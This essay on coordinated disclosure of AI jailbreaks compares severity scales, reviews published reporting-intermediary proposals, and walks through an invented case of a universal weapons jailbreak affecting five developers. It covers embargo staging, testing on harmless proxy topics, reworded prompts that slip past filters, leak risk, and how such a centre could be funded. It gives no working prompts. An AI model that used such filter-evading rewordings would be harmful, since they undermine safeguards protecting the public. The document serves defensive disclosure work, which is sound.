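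A jailbreak that works on every vendor and model in the test gets at least four points out of ten on 0DIN's score, whatever it produces. Anthropic's CJS would presumably rate the same jailbreak zero if its output were already in standard textbooks. 0DIN's score is more useful to a coordinator deciding how many companies to warn, and Anthropic's is more useful to someone deciding whether to take a model offline.

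### Who wrote the scale, and who applies it

Anthropic proposed the CJS scale weeks after the government had overruled its view of a jailbreak, and the scale's most powerful rule supports that view. That doesn't make the rule wrong, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do shouldn't shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic's partners include Amazon, which thought the finding worth raising with the Treasury Secretary. But all the named partners sell AI models or access to them, so they share an interest in a scale that rates most jailbreaks as minor.

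Techzine accuses Anthropic of trying to set the rules for the whole industry. The draft the Frontier Model Forum published in November has more companies behind it, but they are still developers. Resilient Cyber would rather the work moved to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. The article's author is a founding member of the scoring project, as are people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US agencies. Developers would therefore still have a say, but would share it with others.

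The more pressing problem is that Anthropic applies the scale to its own product. It drafted the criteria, and it scores the jailbreaks of Fable 5 that finders send to its programme on HackerOne. It also decides how urgently to act on those scores, and has promised to start deploying countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. A finder who disagrees with a score can do little except complain in public.

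### Judging 495 hackers' claims

There has been one fairly large public attempt to judge claims about flaws in a language model. At the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2024, 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how a panel reviewed the results and awarded cash.

The panel asked whether a participant had shown that the public needed clearer information about what OLMo was for, what it could do or what hazards it posed. If so, the panel could change the model's documentation. It didn't use a severity scale. Suppose the documentation claimed OLMo would refuse to recommend drug doses, and a participant showed that it recommended them in a third of attempts. The panel could decide that the claim was wrong without estimating how many people might be hurt.

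That question is much easier to answer than how severe a jailbreak is, and two panels would probably agree on it more often. But it rewards vagueness, because a developer that promises little will seldom have to correct anything. It also wouldn't have helped with Fable 5, since Anthropic had already said publicly that people would find jailbreaks.

The exercise also wasn't independent. OLMo's own safety staff made up the panel, and more than half of the paper's authors worked at the Allen Institute. The Institute had less reason than a commercial developer to dismiss embarrassing results, and it publishes OLMo's weights, so outsiders could test the panel's decisions, which they couldn't do with a closed model. A second panel with no ties to the Institute would have to review the same submissions to establish whether the first judged consistently. The paper recommends better practices for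 handling and writing reports and for staffing safety programmes, which suggests that much of the difficulty was organisational.

### What a verifier needs

A verifier needs access to the model as it was when the finder tested it and to the repaired version. It also needs access to other developers' models, because it can't measure capability gain from one product alone. Developers would have to promise not to close the verifier's accounts when its tests trigger their safeguards.

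The assessors need two kinds of expertise. Someone who is good at jailbreaks can determine how reliably a technique works, but may not know whether the output would help a skilled hacker or virologist. CJS scores capability gain and ease of weaponisation separately, so a verifier could assign them to different people. Experts will still disagree, as NSABB's members did over bird flu. A split verdict with reasons would be more useful to a government than a single combined score.

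The scoring criteria should be public before a dispute begins, with worked examples for each severity level. Otherwise, each side will favour whichever criteria support its case. At least two assessors should score each flaw separately before discussing it, and the verifier should publish how often they agree.

Finally, the finder and the developer both need a way to appeal to people who took no part in the first decision. An appeal is useless if the model goes offline in 90 minutes, but waiting for one could leave a dangerous jailbreak in use. The verifier could therefore recommend a temporary restriction. Anthropic already had a suitable one. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that the company was sending some risky requests to a weaker model until its new classifier was ready. Most users could have kept Fable 5 under that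 restriction while someone worked out whether Amazon's finding was serious.

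## How would an AI reporting intermediary work, step by step?

An assessment of a jailbreak's severity is of little use until it reaches people who can act on it. Four published proposals describe a body that would pass these assessments on. So far, people have tried only parts of the proposals, such as the judging panel at DEF CON in 2024 and the FLARE-AI form.

### Four proposals

Cattell and colleagues proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure in 2024. It relies on a *model card*, the developer's description of a model's purpose and limits. Anyone who finds the model behaving outside that description can send the developer examples. If the developer rejects the report, the user can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can examine confidential data that the developer won't show the user, for instance to check whether the examples are typical. Cattell and colleagues planned to have independent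 experts on the panel at DEF CON, but safety staff for the tested model judged the reports instead.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a US government office to collect reports of dangerous AI capabilities, such as helping to make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or evading human control. The law would require developers to report these capabilities, and others could report them voluntarily. The office would pass the reports to working groups of agencies and companies, one for each kind of threat. The paper estimates that the office could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports with 15 staff and $8 million a year.

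*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Appel and 32 others, 2025) proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center. The center would handle flaws that affect many developers and send each report to everyone in the supply chain who can help. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed in August 2026 would handle only jailbreaks of models already in use.

| | Coordinated Flaw Disclosure | Dual-use capabilities office | Disclosure Coordination Center | Jailbreak clearinghouse |
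|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Behaviour outside the model card's terms | Dangerous capabilities | Flaws in general-purpose AI | Jailbreaks |
| Reporters | Any user | Developers by law; evaluators, researchers and whistleblowers by choice | Outside evaluators and users | Users and researchers who pass an identity check |
| Recipients | The developer, then a panel on appeal | Government agencies, AI companies and others who can defend against the threat | Data providers, developers, hosts, app makers and agencies | All affected developers and relevant government bodies, at the same time |
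| Powers | The panel can recognise a flaw that the developer rejected | Sorts reports and escalates the worst to the National Security Council | Sets disclosure periods and handles requests to extend them | Grades severity, runs the embargo and pays finders |
| Publication | After the developer has had time to act; 90 days in its example | No fixed date; defenders get as much time as possible | After a delay that the centre sets for sensitive flaws | The finder publishes after a limited embargo, and the clearinghouse publishes statistics |

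### Flaws and capabilities

The proposals differ mainly because O'Brien and colleagues address dangerous capabilities rather than flaws. The developer is usually the right party to tell about a flaw because it didn't want the flaw, but it may have built a dangerous capability on purpose.

In one hypothetical example, a company discovers before release that its model can find and exploit weaknesses in essential systems such as power grids. Government agencies and the company leave the model unchanged and use it to find and patch the weaknesses, so a hostile state that develops a similar model a year later achieves very little. This outcome assumes that the owners of those systems can install the patches within a year.

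The example also helps explain why the proposal has no publication deadline. A deadline pressures someone to finish a fix, but here the work is spread across hundreds of organisations. O'Brien and colleagues also expect other developers to reach the same capability more cheaply eventually, so secrecy only gives defenders extra time to prepare.

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) argues that incident reports aren't enough because they arrive after the harm. It suggests that existing channels might be able to handle vulnerabilities in AI systems, perhaps with help from information sharing and analysis centres. That now looks optimistic, since the planned centre for AI hasn't opened.

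Capabilities are harder to define than flaws. Many of the 66 experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed said existing definitions were too vague. A company might then report everything to avoid liability, or hold back because it isn't sure legal protections cover its report. Several experts also warned that capabilities can grow in small steps, none of which seems worth reporting.

The other three proposals handle flaws, but address different problems. Cattell and colleagues were partly concerned with disputed claims about bias, where a user's evidence may also be biased, so they wanted a panel that could hear both sides. Longpre and colleagues were concerned about reports that never reach other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to confidentiality agreements that never end and to developers assessing their own failures.

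Coordinated Flaw Disclosure is weak on jailbreaks because it lets developers exclude known problems that they can't or don't intend to fix within a year. One of its sample exclusions is for a language model "with no protections", and a developer could write a similar one for jailbreaks to avoid accountability for them. The proposal partly offsets this by extending the model card to cover any use that becomes common, even if the developer didn't plan for it.

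A weapons jailbreak shows both that a safeguard has failed and that the model behind it can help with a weapon. The developer can repair the safeguard, but people who defend against the weapon may also need to know. An intermediary that handled such a case would therefore need to combine parts of several proposals.

### Taking in the report

Suppose the imagined researcher's weapons jailbreak is universal and works on five companies' models. Companies A, B, C and D run their models on their own servers, while E has released its model's weights for anyone to download. She reports the jailbreak to a new intermediary, the centre. The centre, its timetable and its test results are invented.

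She first fills in a short form with the models' names and versions, the dates of her tests, and the number of attempts and successes, but not the prompt itself. She also states who else knows, whether she has signed a confidentiality agreement, and when she hopes to publish. A member of staff replies the same day and gives her an encrypted channel, which only two assessors can open, for sending the prompt. She doesn't send the dangerous answers, because the assessors can check those for themselves.

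Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the intermediary to check the identity of everyone who submits a jailbreak. This would make a confidentiality agreement enforceable, but it would exclude people who will only report anonymously. The intermediary could verify a finder's identity without giving their name to developers. It could also accept anonymous reports, provided it doesn't share confidential information with those finders.

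O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving known, reliable reporters an electronic signature that moves their reports up the queue. That would save time, but staff would still have to review the other reports promptly, since an unknown reporter can also find a universal jailbreak.

The centre then decides whether the report needs an embargo. Transluce treats a weakness as a security vulnerability, which means the developer gets advance notice, if three conditions hold: people widely agree that the behaviour is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to do concrete harm, and a specific technical fix is feasible. The jailbreak probably meets all three for A, B, C and D. The last condition is doubtful for E, because E can't change copies of its model that people have already downloaded. But the companies that host E's model for customers can add filters, so an embargo is still useful.

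Before the assessors open the prompt, the researcher and the centre agree on terms. She will keep the prompt confidential, and the centre will publish a summary by day 45 unless it gives her a written reason for an extension. After that, she may describe her work in general terms and take credit for it.

### Testing with little dangerous output

The assessors need to find out how well the technique works without collecting weapons instructions. They begin with a harmless topic that the developers have agreed to block for testing, such as an invented chemical. In 100 attempts on each model, the jailbreak succeeds 62 times on A, 41 on B, 18 on C, 3 on D and 80 on E.

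They also try the model of another company, F, which refuses all 100 times. F's model may still be vulnerable, because a jailbreak that works as rarely as it does on D can fail 100 times in a row. The centre records F as "not reproduced" and plans to send the company a general warning.

Tests on a harmless topic can't fully show how the models handle weapons questions, because some developers add extra filters for those. A specialist therefore asks each model a few real questions, stops each answer as soon as it is clear whether it would help an attacker, and records her judgement instead of the text. She can run E's model on a computer with no internet connection. The other four models' answers will remain in their companies' logs, so the centre has to tell those companies which records to restrict.

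Some tests could be illegal. O'Brien and colleagues warn that someone who prompts a model until it infers classified nuclear information could face charges under US secrecy laws. The centre should pass nuclear cases to an agency with the authority to test them.

The assessors must also decide how urgent the case is. They can't use the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale, which covers only cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want outside specialists to check any output that appears to meet the criteria for a serious jailbreak.

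O'Brien and colleagues prefer a scale that ends in a decision. They suggest adapting one that CISA uses for software flaws, whose results include "track", "attend" and "act". They also want assessors to agree on rough quantities for terms like "high", because one assessor might use it for a capability that could kill ten people and another only for one that could kill a thousand. In the invented case, both assessors choose "act" and write down their reasons.

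### What each extra recipient costs

The centre now has to decide whom to tell. The five developers clearly need to know. Another 35 organisations might be able to help, including companies that host E's model, government agencies and suppliers of materials that an attacker would need. But anyone who receives the prompt could leak it.

A simple illustration shows how quickly this risk grows. If each of *n* recipients leaks with probability *q* during the embargo, and each does so independently of the others, the chance that the secret holds is:

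(1 − q)ⁿ

| Chance that each recipient leaks (invented) | 5 recipients | 40 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% | 82% |
| 2% | 90% | 45% |
| 5% | 77% | 13% |

If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking the secret, it would probably survive with five recipients but would be more likely than not to leak with 40. Leaving someone out also has a downside. The centre might be tempted to skip D because the jailbreak rarely works on D's model. Adding D as the fifth recipient raises the chance of a leak from 7.8% to 9.6%.

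Suppose an early leak would do 100 units of harm. Telling D then adds 1.8 units of expected harm. If there is a 10% chance that an attacker finds the jailbreak independently during the embargo, and a warning to D would prevent 30 units of harm when that happens, the warning prevents 3 units of expected harm, so the centre should tell D. These numbers are also invented, but the comparison is useful because the centre has to state what a recipient could do with the warning. A small host that cannot filter requests would prevent no harm, so telling it would only add risk.

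D would also be exposed when the embargo ends, because it would learn of the jailbreak on the same day as attackers and have no repair ready. For an affected developer, this is probably a stronger argument for early notice than the chance that someone else finds the technique.

The formula assumes that leaks are independent, which is doubtful because recipients may use the same messaging service, hire from one another and get calls from the same journalists. If some of them tend to leak together, the formula overstates the risk of a long list. In the extreme case, where either all 40 recipients leak or none do, the chance of secrecy would be 98% instead of 45%.

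Other common causes make a leak more likely, and shortening the list does little to prevent them. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of breaking into the centre's own system. The secret would then hold 81% of the time with five recipients and 40% with 40. A repair can also reveal the secret, as the Linux changes did with Meltdown. And people may be less careful when they know that dozens of others have the same document. The table therefore supports keeping the list short, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often embargoes fail.

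### Notice in stages

The centre can tell organisations at different times and in different amounts of detail, so it doesn't have to choose between telling five and telling 40.

| Day | Recipients | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C, D and E | The prompt, the test results and the publication date |
| 4 | One government contact | The severity, the affected models and the kind of weapon, without the prompt |
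| 11 | Large hosts of E's model | A filter that recognises the technique |
| 11 | Suppliers of materials an attacker would need | The kinds of order to watch for |
| 25 | F and other developers | A general description they can use to test their own models |
| 45 | The public | A summary |

Only five companies receive the prompt. If another company leaks what it was told, it can reveal that a serious jailbreak exists and perhaps roughly how it works, but not the prompt itself. By the time F and the remaining developers hear about the jailbreak, some of the affected models should be better protected, so a leak would also do less damage.

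Barton-Cooper and Gleave want all affected developers and governments to hear about a vulnerability at the same time. The centre follows that rule for developers because a company told a week early could announce its fix while its competitors were still exposed. It has less reason to send governments the full prompt, because an agency needs it to test the models but not to warn hospitals or police.

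The hosts are harder to protect. They need help quickly because copies of E's model are already in use, but they can't build a filter without seeing examples, so the centre asks E to build one for them. An attacker with access to the filter might work out what it blocks, so the hosts have to keep it private too.

Fairness requires a written rule for each stage. The centre should admit every organisation that can do the same job and meet the same security standard, whatever its size. Otherwise it may leave out small companies, as the Meltdown embargo did.

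### The deadline and the repair

The proposals leave the length of the embargo fairly open. Longpre and Appel would let their coordination centre set a period for each sensitive flaw and help settle requests for more time. Cattell and colleagues cite researchers who told OpenAI about a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data and published it after 90 days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask only for a "reasonable time to fix".

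The centre chooses 45 days, the same as CERT/CC. It also requires A, B, C and D to have some temporary protection by day 11, such as sending suspicious requests to a weaker model. A developer that wants more than 45 days must show that its temporary protection works and explain what remains to be done.

No extension would repair the copies of E's model that people have already downloaded, so the centre bases E's date on when the main hosts can install the filter rather than on when E will finish its next version.

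A adds a filter on day 6 and reports that it has fixed the problem. The assessors find that the original prompt no longer works, but reworded versions still succeed in 11 of 200 attempts. A tries again, and on day 30 all 300 of the assessors' attempts fail. If those attempts are representative and independent, the centre can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. The centre still describes the jailbreak as "reduced" rather than "fixed", because a determined attacker may think of wordings that the assessors didn't.

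Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the intermediary host shared data that developers can use to train their filters. B and C could then train on the rewordings that defeated A's first attempt. This would probably save weeks of duplicated work, but the data would be a valuable target for thieves. Kraprayoon and colleagues think an independent coordinator might need legal protection from antitrust lawsuits if it passes safety information between AI companies.

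The case shouldn't end when the tests succeed, because a developer's next model may have the same weakness. Cattell and colleagues want the system that holds accepted reports to keep the examples from those reports and rerun them regularly. The centre could do this automatically with the harmless test topic and bring in a specialist only when an old jailbreak starts working again.

### What the public gets

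On day 45 the centre publishes a summary that lists the affected models and versions, the kind of harm and the general type of technique. It also gives the dates when each developer heard about the jailbreak and added protection, and how much the jailbreak's success rate changed. Outsiders can use these details to see which companies have fixed what, which was unclear from CERT/CC's note on the two jailbreaks of 2025.

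The summary leaves out the prompt, the rewordings and the weapons questions, but even a general description could reveal too much. Before publication, the centre could ask a skilled tester who has never seen the prompt to spend a day trying to recreate it from the draft. If she succeeds, the draft needs to be vaguer.

Once a year the centre also publishes the kind of statistics that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want: how many jailbreaks it confirmed, how serious they were and how long each model took to repair. Comparing models by the number of jailbreaks can mislead, because a popular model attracts more testers and so may have more confirmed jailbreaks than a weaker model that hardly anyone examines.

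The prompt and the rewordings go into managed access, similar to the system IBBIS runs for Microsoft's altered toxins. An evaluator who wants to check A's repair can apply for them, as can a new developer that wants to test its first model. Someone studying only how quickly companies respond can get the test results without the prompts. The centre holds none of the model's answers about weapons because the specialist never saved any.

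Every year the centre reviews whether the restrictions are still needed. It could release the prompt once the prompt no longer works on any model that would give dangerous help. That may take years, because people can keep using old copies of E's model.

### If a developer won't act

Suppose C replies that the jailbreak isn't serious and that the company plans to do nothing. The centre sends the dispute to a panel like the one Cattell and colleagues proposed. C can show the panel confidential evidence, such as a second filter that blocks weapons answers before users see them. If the evidence is good, the centre lowers its rating of the jailbreak.

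Even if the panel agrees with the centre, C can still refuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that when a developer overrules an independent assessment in its own reporting programme, its leaders should have to sign the decision, and it should appear in the published statistics. The centre could ask companies that join to make the same commitment. An executive who has to sign a refusal may look at the evidence more carefully than a safety team with a long list of other problems.

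If C does not reply, the centre tries C's security team, then its safety team, then its senior managers, and records the date of each attempt. If nobody answers by day 11, the centre warns the government contact and any large companies that build products on C's model, so they can add their own filters.

The centre then publishes on day 45 anyway and lists C as warned but still vulnerable. This decision is difficult because attackers learn which model to try. However, C's customers can't protect themselves if they don't know about the vulnerability, and delaying publication whenever a company ignored the centre would reward companies for ignoring it. The best compromise is probably to name C but give less detail about the technique than the centre would have given if C had fixed its model.

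An intermediary without legal powers can't do much more than this. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (September 2026) finds no broad US requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. But it notes that the Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. If C kept advertising strong protection against weapons requests, the centre's dated warnings might become evidence.

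### If the finding leaks

On day 12, someone posts a working version of the prompt on a public forum. The centre should already have a plan, because it won't have time to negotiate one with five companies.

The intermediary warns all five developers within the hour and asks them to tighten their temporary protection, even if this wrongly blocks more requests for a few days. It also sends F and the other unaffected developers the general description they were due to receive on day 25, since withholding it achieves little when attackers can read the full prompt.

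The centre publishes a short warning on the same day. It names the affected models and says what users and companies can do, but it doesn't link to the post or confirm that the prompt works. Official confirmation would save people who want to misuse the prompt the trouble of testing it, and would draw more attention to the post. The full summary can wait until the developers have better fixes.

The researcher also needs an answer quickly, because she has little reason to stay silent about her own work if strangers are already discussing the vulnerability in public. The centre releases her from the embargo on general information but asks her not to publish her rewordings, which may still get past the new filters.

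Finding out who leaked the prompt is less urgent, but it affects whom the centre can trust next time. The centre could have prepared by giving each of the five developers a slightly different wording, after checking that every version worked. If the posted prompt matches D's version, the leak probably came from D or from someone who broke into D's systems.

If it matches none of them, there may have been no leak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how researchers found many universal jailbreaks by combining simple public techniques, so a stranger could well have found the same one. The centre should investigate before it accuses anyone, and in the meantime the developers have to respond in the same way.

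## Who should run and pay for an AI reporting intermediary?

A real reporting centre would need an owner and a budget, as well as the assessors, encrypted channel and timetable in the hypothetical five-company jailbreak example. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that their proposed office would cost $8 million a year. Any large AI developer could pay that alone, but the centre would then be assessing its only funder.

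Five kinds of organisation could plausibly run an AI reporting intermediary: a government agency, an industry body, a university or federally funded research centre, an independent non-profit, or a network of bodies in several countries. Two recent American failures are relevant to the choice, one involving a contract and the other a missed report.

### How CVE nearly stopped

The CVE catalogue, which gives software flaws their reference numbers, has one sponsor, CISA, and one operator, MITRE. In April 2025 MITRE warned in a letter that its contract would expire on the 16th. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025) reported that the website would stay up but MITRE would add no new records after that date. MITRE expected a lapse to harm national databases, security tools and critical infrastructure.

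CISA extended its CVE program contract with MITRE at the last minute. It used an option in the $57.8 million contract to continue until 16 March 2026, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*.

Hartman, writing for CISA in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, said there had been "no funding issue", only a problem with administering the contract, whereas MITRE said CISA had "identified incremental funding". If CISA is right, the episode is no more reassuring, because it means a programme can come within a day of stopping even when its sponsor has the money.

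Other organisations began preparing for a second crisis. Some CVE board members set up the CVE Foundation, a non-profit, to look for a way to run the catalogue without depending on one government. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, developed its own system for identifying flaws, and VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply ran out.

The feared second crisis in CVE's funding didn't happen. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported in March that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. Sources said that CVE's funding now came from a protected line in CISA's budget rather than from leftover money. But MITRE has refused to show the contract to a member of CVE's own board, and a freedom of information request for it had gone unanswered. In April, CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik told Infosecurity Magazine that funding "has never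 been an issue". That month, IT Brew's *The industry’s beloved CVE program is due for a change* (2026) quoted another board member, Katie Noble of Intel, as saying that funding was still a large issue. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the contract.

As of early December 2026, CVE is running and CISA still leads it. A law could make this arrangement harder to undo, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, described a plan to write CISA's role into the annual defence bill. Officials have warned that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). Public discussion has moved on to the quality of CVE records, and O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, asks what CISA's new framework for improving them will mean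 for businesses.

The CVE programme had an unused option to extend its contract and an industry that depended on the programme. A new AI centre would have neither, so it should hold a financial reserve from the start.

### The report that didn't reach CISA

GitGuardian, whose researcher found CISA's keys in a public code repository, published its own timeline in *How we got a CISA GitHub leak taken down in 26 hours* (2026). A contractor had put the files on a personal GitHub account in November 2025. The files included administrator keys for three cloud servers and passwords for dozens of internal systems.

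By 13 May 2026, GitGuardian's automated system had sent nine emails to the person who uploaded the files. On 14 May the company's researchers reported the leak through CERT/CC's portal and tried personal contacts. By the next morning they had received only an automatic acknowledgement. With a weekend approaching, they turned to the journalist Brian Krebs and to partners who could contact CISA directly. They reached the agency that afternoon, and the files went offline the same day.

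KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that CISA had ignored nine alerts, but according to GitGuardian's timeline, the alerts went by email to the contractor, so CISA may never have seen them.

CISA blamed the problem on unclear channels for receiving reports about its own systems. It also had no plan for a leak on GitHub and had to write one during the response. It says it is making the channels clearer and that nobody used the leaked credentials outside its own environments.

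CISA's disclosure platform and the portal GitGuardian attributes to CERT/CC appear to be the same one, since CISA was paying for VINCE and CERT/CC was hosting it. If so, the report stalled at the best-known intermediary in the field. CERT/CC promises to respond within three days, and it hadn't broken that promise. Three days is reasonable for a flaw in an image library, but far too slow for working keys to government servers.

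An AI intermediary would therefore need someone on call and a short public list of what counts as an emergency. It would also need a separate organisation to receive reports about the intermediary itself. A finder who discovers that strangers can read the intermediary's files shouldn't have to report it through the same system.

### Comparing the hosts

The ratings in this table are judgements, and a well-run example of any host could beat a badly run example of another.

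| Host | Access to models | Legal power | Independence | Security | Speed | Stability of funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Good, by agreement or law | Strongest | Weak: it can punish reporters, and elections change its priorities | Can hold classified material, but attracts spies | Fast in an emergency, slow to set up | Large budgets that depend on politics |
| Industry body | Best | Only what members sign | Weak towards its members | Good if the group stays small | Fast for members | Good while members see a benefit |
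| University or federally funded centre | By agreement | None | Fairly good, though sponsors have influence | Experienced staff, but sponsors may see findings | Days | Often depends on one contract |
| Independent non-profit | By agreement, which developers can end | None | Potentially the best | Has to build its defences from nothing | Quick decisions, few staff | Poor without an endowment |
| International network | Uneven | Differs by country | Strong against any one government | Depends on the weakest member | Slowest | Survives the loss of a member |

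A *government agency* could use powers that nobody else has to demand a developer's logs, test a jailbreak that might reveal nuclear secrets, and order a dangerous model offline. Supporters can also cite CISA's record with CVE. A CISA official quoted in Starks (2026), *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, said the agency would keep running CVE "just as we've done for more than 25 years without fail". But the Atlantic Council reports that CISA has a reduced workforce and no confirmed director, and that the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal body that investigated major intrusions, ceased to exist in early 2025. An AI intermediary inside the government could disappear just as quickly.

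A narrower government programme may come first. The House's defence bill would create a programme to track and repair AI flaws and incidents across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme would cover the department's own systems, so it probably wouldn't help someone trying to report a jailbreak of a public chatbot.

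An *industry body* such as the Frontier Model Forum could get a jailbreak within the hour to the right engineers, who could test it on models that outsiders can't see. Its members would also be paying for something they use. But companies would be grading themselves, as they do in cloud computing. In 2024 Microsoft and Google said they would issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in their cloud services, even those that customers don't need to fix. A provider can still avoid publishing a flaw by rating it just below critical. The Atlantic Council argues that letting providers decide what to disclose distorts the public data.

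The main argument for a *university or federally funded centre* is that CERT/CC already exists. It has analysts, a working platform, decades of contacts with vendors and a route for reports from FLARE-AI. However, an organisation of this kind runs CVE, which nearly closed, and CERT/CC shares some findings with its government sponsors.

An *independent non-profit* could promise finders that no government or developer will see a report without a reason, and it could take money from many countries. It is less certain that anyone will pay for independence once a crisis has passed. After CVE's funding improved, Pete Allor, a co-founder of the CVE Foundation, told CSO Online, "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?" That is sensible if the catalogue works, but it leaves CVE with only one sponsor.

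Supporters of an *international network* want a system that no single government can shut down. CVE already works partly this way, since hundreds of organisations can assign its numbers. But an AI network would have to share not only numbers but also secrets, which each new member could leak.

For the United States, the best starting point is probably CERT/CC or a similar centre, with a separate budget for AI and several funders. Such a centre already has analysts and trust, which take years to build, and its funding could be changed within a year. It could get access to models through contracts with developers, and refer a case to the government when a developer ignores a serious danger. A non-profit would be better if CERT/CC's sponsors insisted on seeing every prompt, or if foreign developers refused to work with CERT/CC.

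### A store worth stealing

Whoever hosts the centre will hold material that thieves want, as CISA now does by hosting VINCE-NT and its reports of unfixed flaws. CISA's leak shows how long it can take to recover from a mistake. The agency took more than 48 hours to cancel the cloud keys. Five days after the first report, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) told CISA about another exposed key, which would have let an attacker read all the source code in one of CISA's GitHub organisations. Two days later, some other leaked credentials were reportedly still in place. But GitGuardian says most of the organisations it contacts take far longer to remove a leak, so another host might have done worse.

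The simplest protection is for the centre to keep fewer dangerous prompts. If it receives five a week and deletes each after 45 days, it will hold about 32 at any time, compared with 1,300 after five years if it deletes none. It will have to keep some under managed access so that others can check the repairs later. It could store those on machines with no internet connection and require two people from different organisations to open them.

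Once the assessors have finished testing, the centre could also leave the prompt with the affected developer and keep only a case number, much as organisations can reserve a CVE number before they publish a flaw. The developer would then control evidence about its own failure. The centre could detect later changes to the prompt by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the text, but it couldn't use the fingerprint to recover a prompt the developer had deleted.

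The centre should also practise for a break-in. GitGuardian (2026) recommends that organisations test, before an emergency, whether they can replace their keys quickly. An outside team could run this test every few months, and the centre could publish how long the replacement took.

### Paying without buying grades

A funder can receive lenient grades without asking for them. If a single company provides half the budget, the assessors will know when they are grading a jailbreak of that company's model. A government funder that wants a reason to restrict a model can influence assessors to grade more harshly, also without asking.

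In its September framework for CVE, CISA suggests measuring governance partly by the number of conflicts of interest the programme identifies and resolves, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026). A low number could mean that there were few conflicts or that nobody looked for them. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said that CVE could already measure many of the framework's proposed indicators but doesn't share them publicly.

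A cap on each funder's share would be a stronger protection. With an $8 million budget and a 20% cap, the centre would need at least five funders, and losing the largest would cost it no more than $1.6 million a year. A reserve of $4 million would cover that gap for two and a half years, or fund the whole centre for six months. The centre could instead be funded by an endowment, like the one Microsoft gave IBBIS for the toxin data, but it would need $200 million to cover its budget by spending 4% a year.

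Developers should pay in advance, with fees based on their size rather than the number or severity of flaws the centre finds. Funders should have no say in choosing the assessors. Each year, an outside panel could regrade a random sample of cases without seeing the original grades, and publish whether the centre had graded the highest-paying companies more leniently. The contracts should also be public. Allor said of CVE that an organisation claiming to serve the public has to explain how it measures the good it does, and that the answer "can't be secret".

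### Reports that end up in court

A developer that tells the centre about a dangerous jailbreak creates a dated record that victims could later use against it in court. Its lawyers may therefore prefer that it report by phone instead of in writing, or not report at all.

Thirty-five business associations made a similar point in a letter of 1 November urging Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to MeriTalk, they argued that the speed of sharing "depends on the legal certainty" the law provides. Their members benefit from its limits on liability, so they have a stake in renewal, but the incentive they describe is real. Renewal wouldn't fully solve the problem for AI, since the Act may not cover jailbreaks that produce weapons guidance.

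Under a 2005 US law, hospitals can report mistakes to approved patient safety organisations, and lawyers generally can't use those reports in a malpractice case, though they can still use the patient's original medical records. A similar law for AI could protect the reports a developer writes for the centre, while courts could still obtain the developer's logs and internal emails.

The objection is that companies would send embarrassing documents to the centre to hide them. Hospitals and patients have fought in court over which records the medical law protects. An AI law could reduce the problem by protecting only documents that a developer creates for the centre, and by ending the protection if the developer does nothing before the repair deadline. Reporting a jailbreak would then leave a company legally safer than staying silent only if it also fixed the jailbreak.

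Lawsuits also complicate the plan to delete prompts. Under US law, an organisation that expects a lawsuit generally has to keep the relevant evidence. The centre could defend a routine 45-day deletion schedule that it had published in advance, but it would have to suspend the schedule for any case likely to reach court. Finders also need protection. If the centre removes a finder's name once it has no more questions for her, as NASA does with pilots, it can't be forced to reveal who she is.

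### More reports than people

Forecasts of new CVE records in 2026 have nearly doubled during the year. In February, FIRST expected about 50,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In September, SC Media cited a forecast of about 96,000. The catalogue had gained more than 67,000 records by 18 September. It has grown by roughly 310 records a day since mid-April, up from 174 a day before that.

Those are only the published records, and analysts also have to read many reports that are never published. According to IT Brew, a security manager at GitHub said that vulnerability reports there had risen by 224% in three months and that the quality of CVE records had fallen. With the same increase, the 15-person office that O'Brien and colleagues designed for up to 1,000 reports a year would receive up to 3,240.

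AI tools are one cause of the increase, but banning AI-written reports would be a mistake, because a model found one of the critical PHP flaws in October. The centre should judge whether a reported flaw is real, regardless of who wrote the report.

The centre would have an advantage over software analysts because many jailbreak reports contain a prompt that a computer can rerun. It could try each prompt 100 times on a harmless test topic before a person reads the report. This would cost little and filter out many invented flaws. A jailbreak that rarely works could still fail all 100 times, so a failed test should move a report down the queue instead of closing it.

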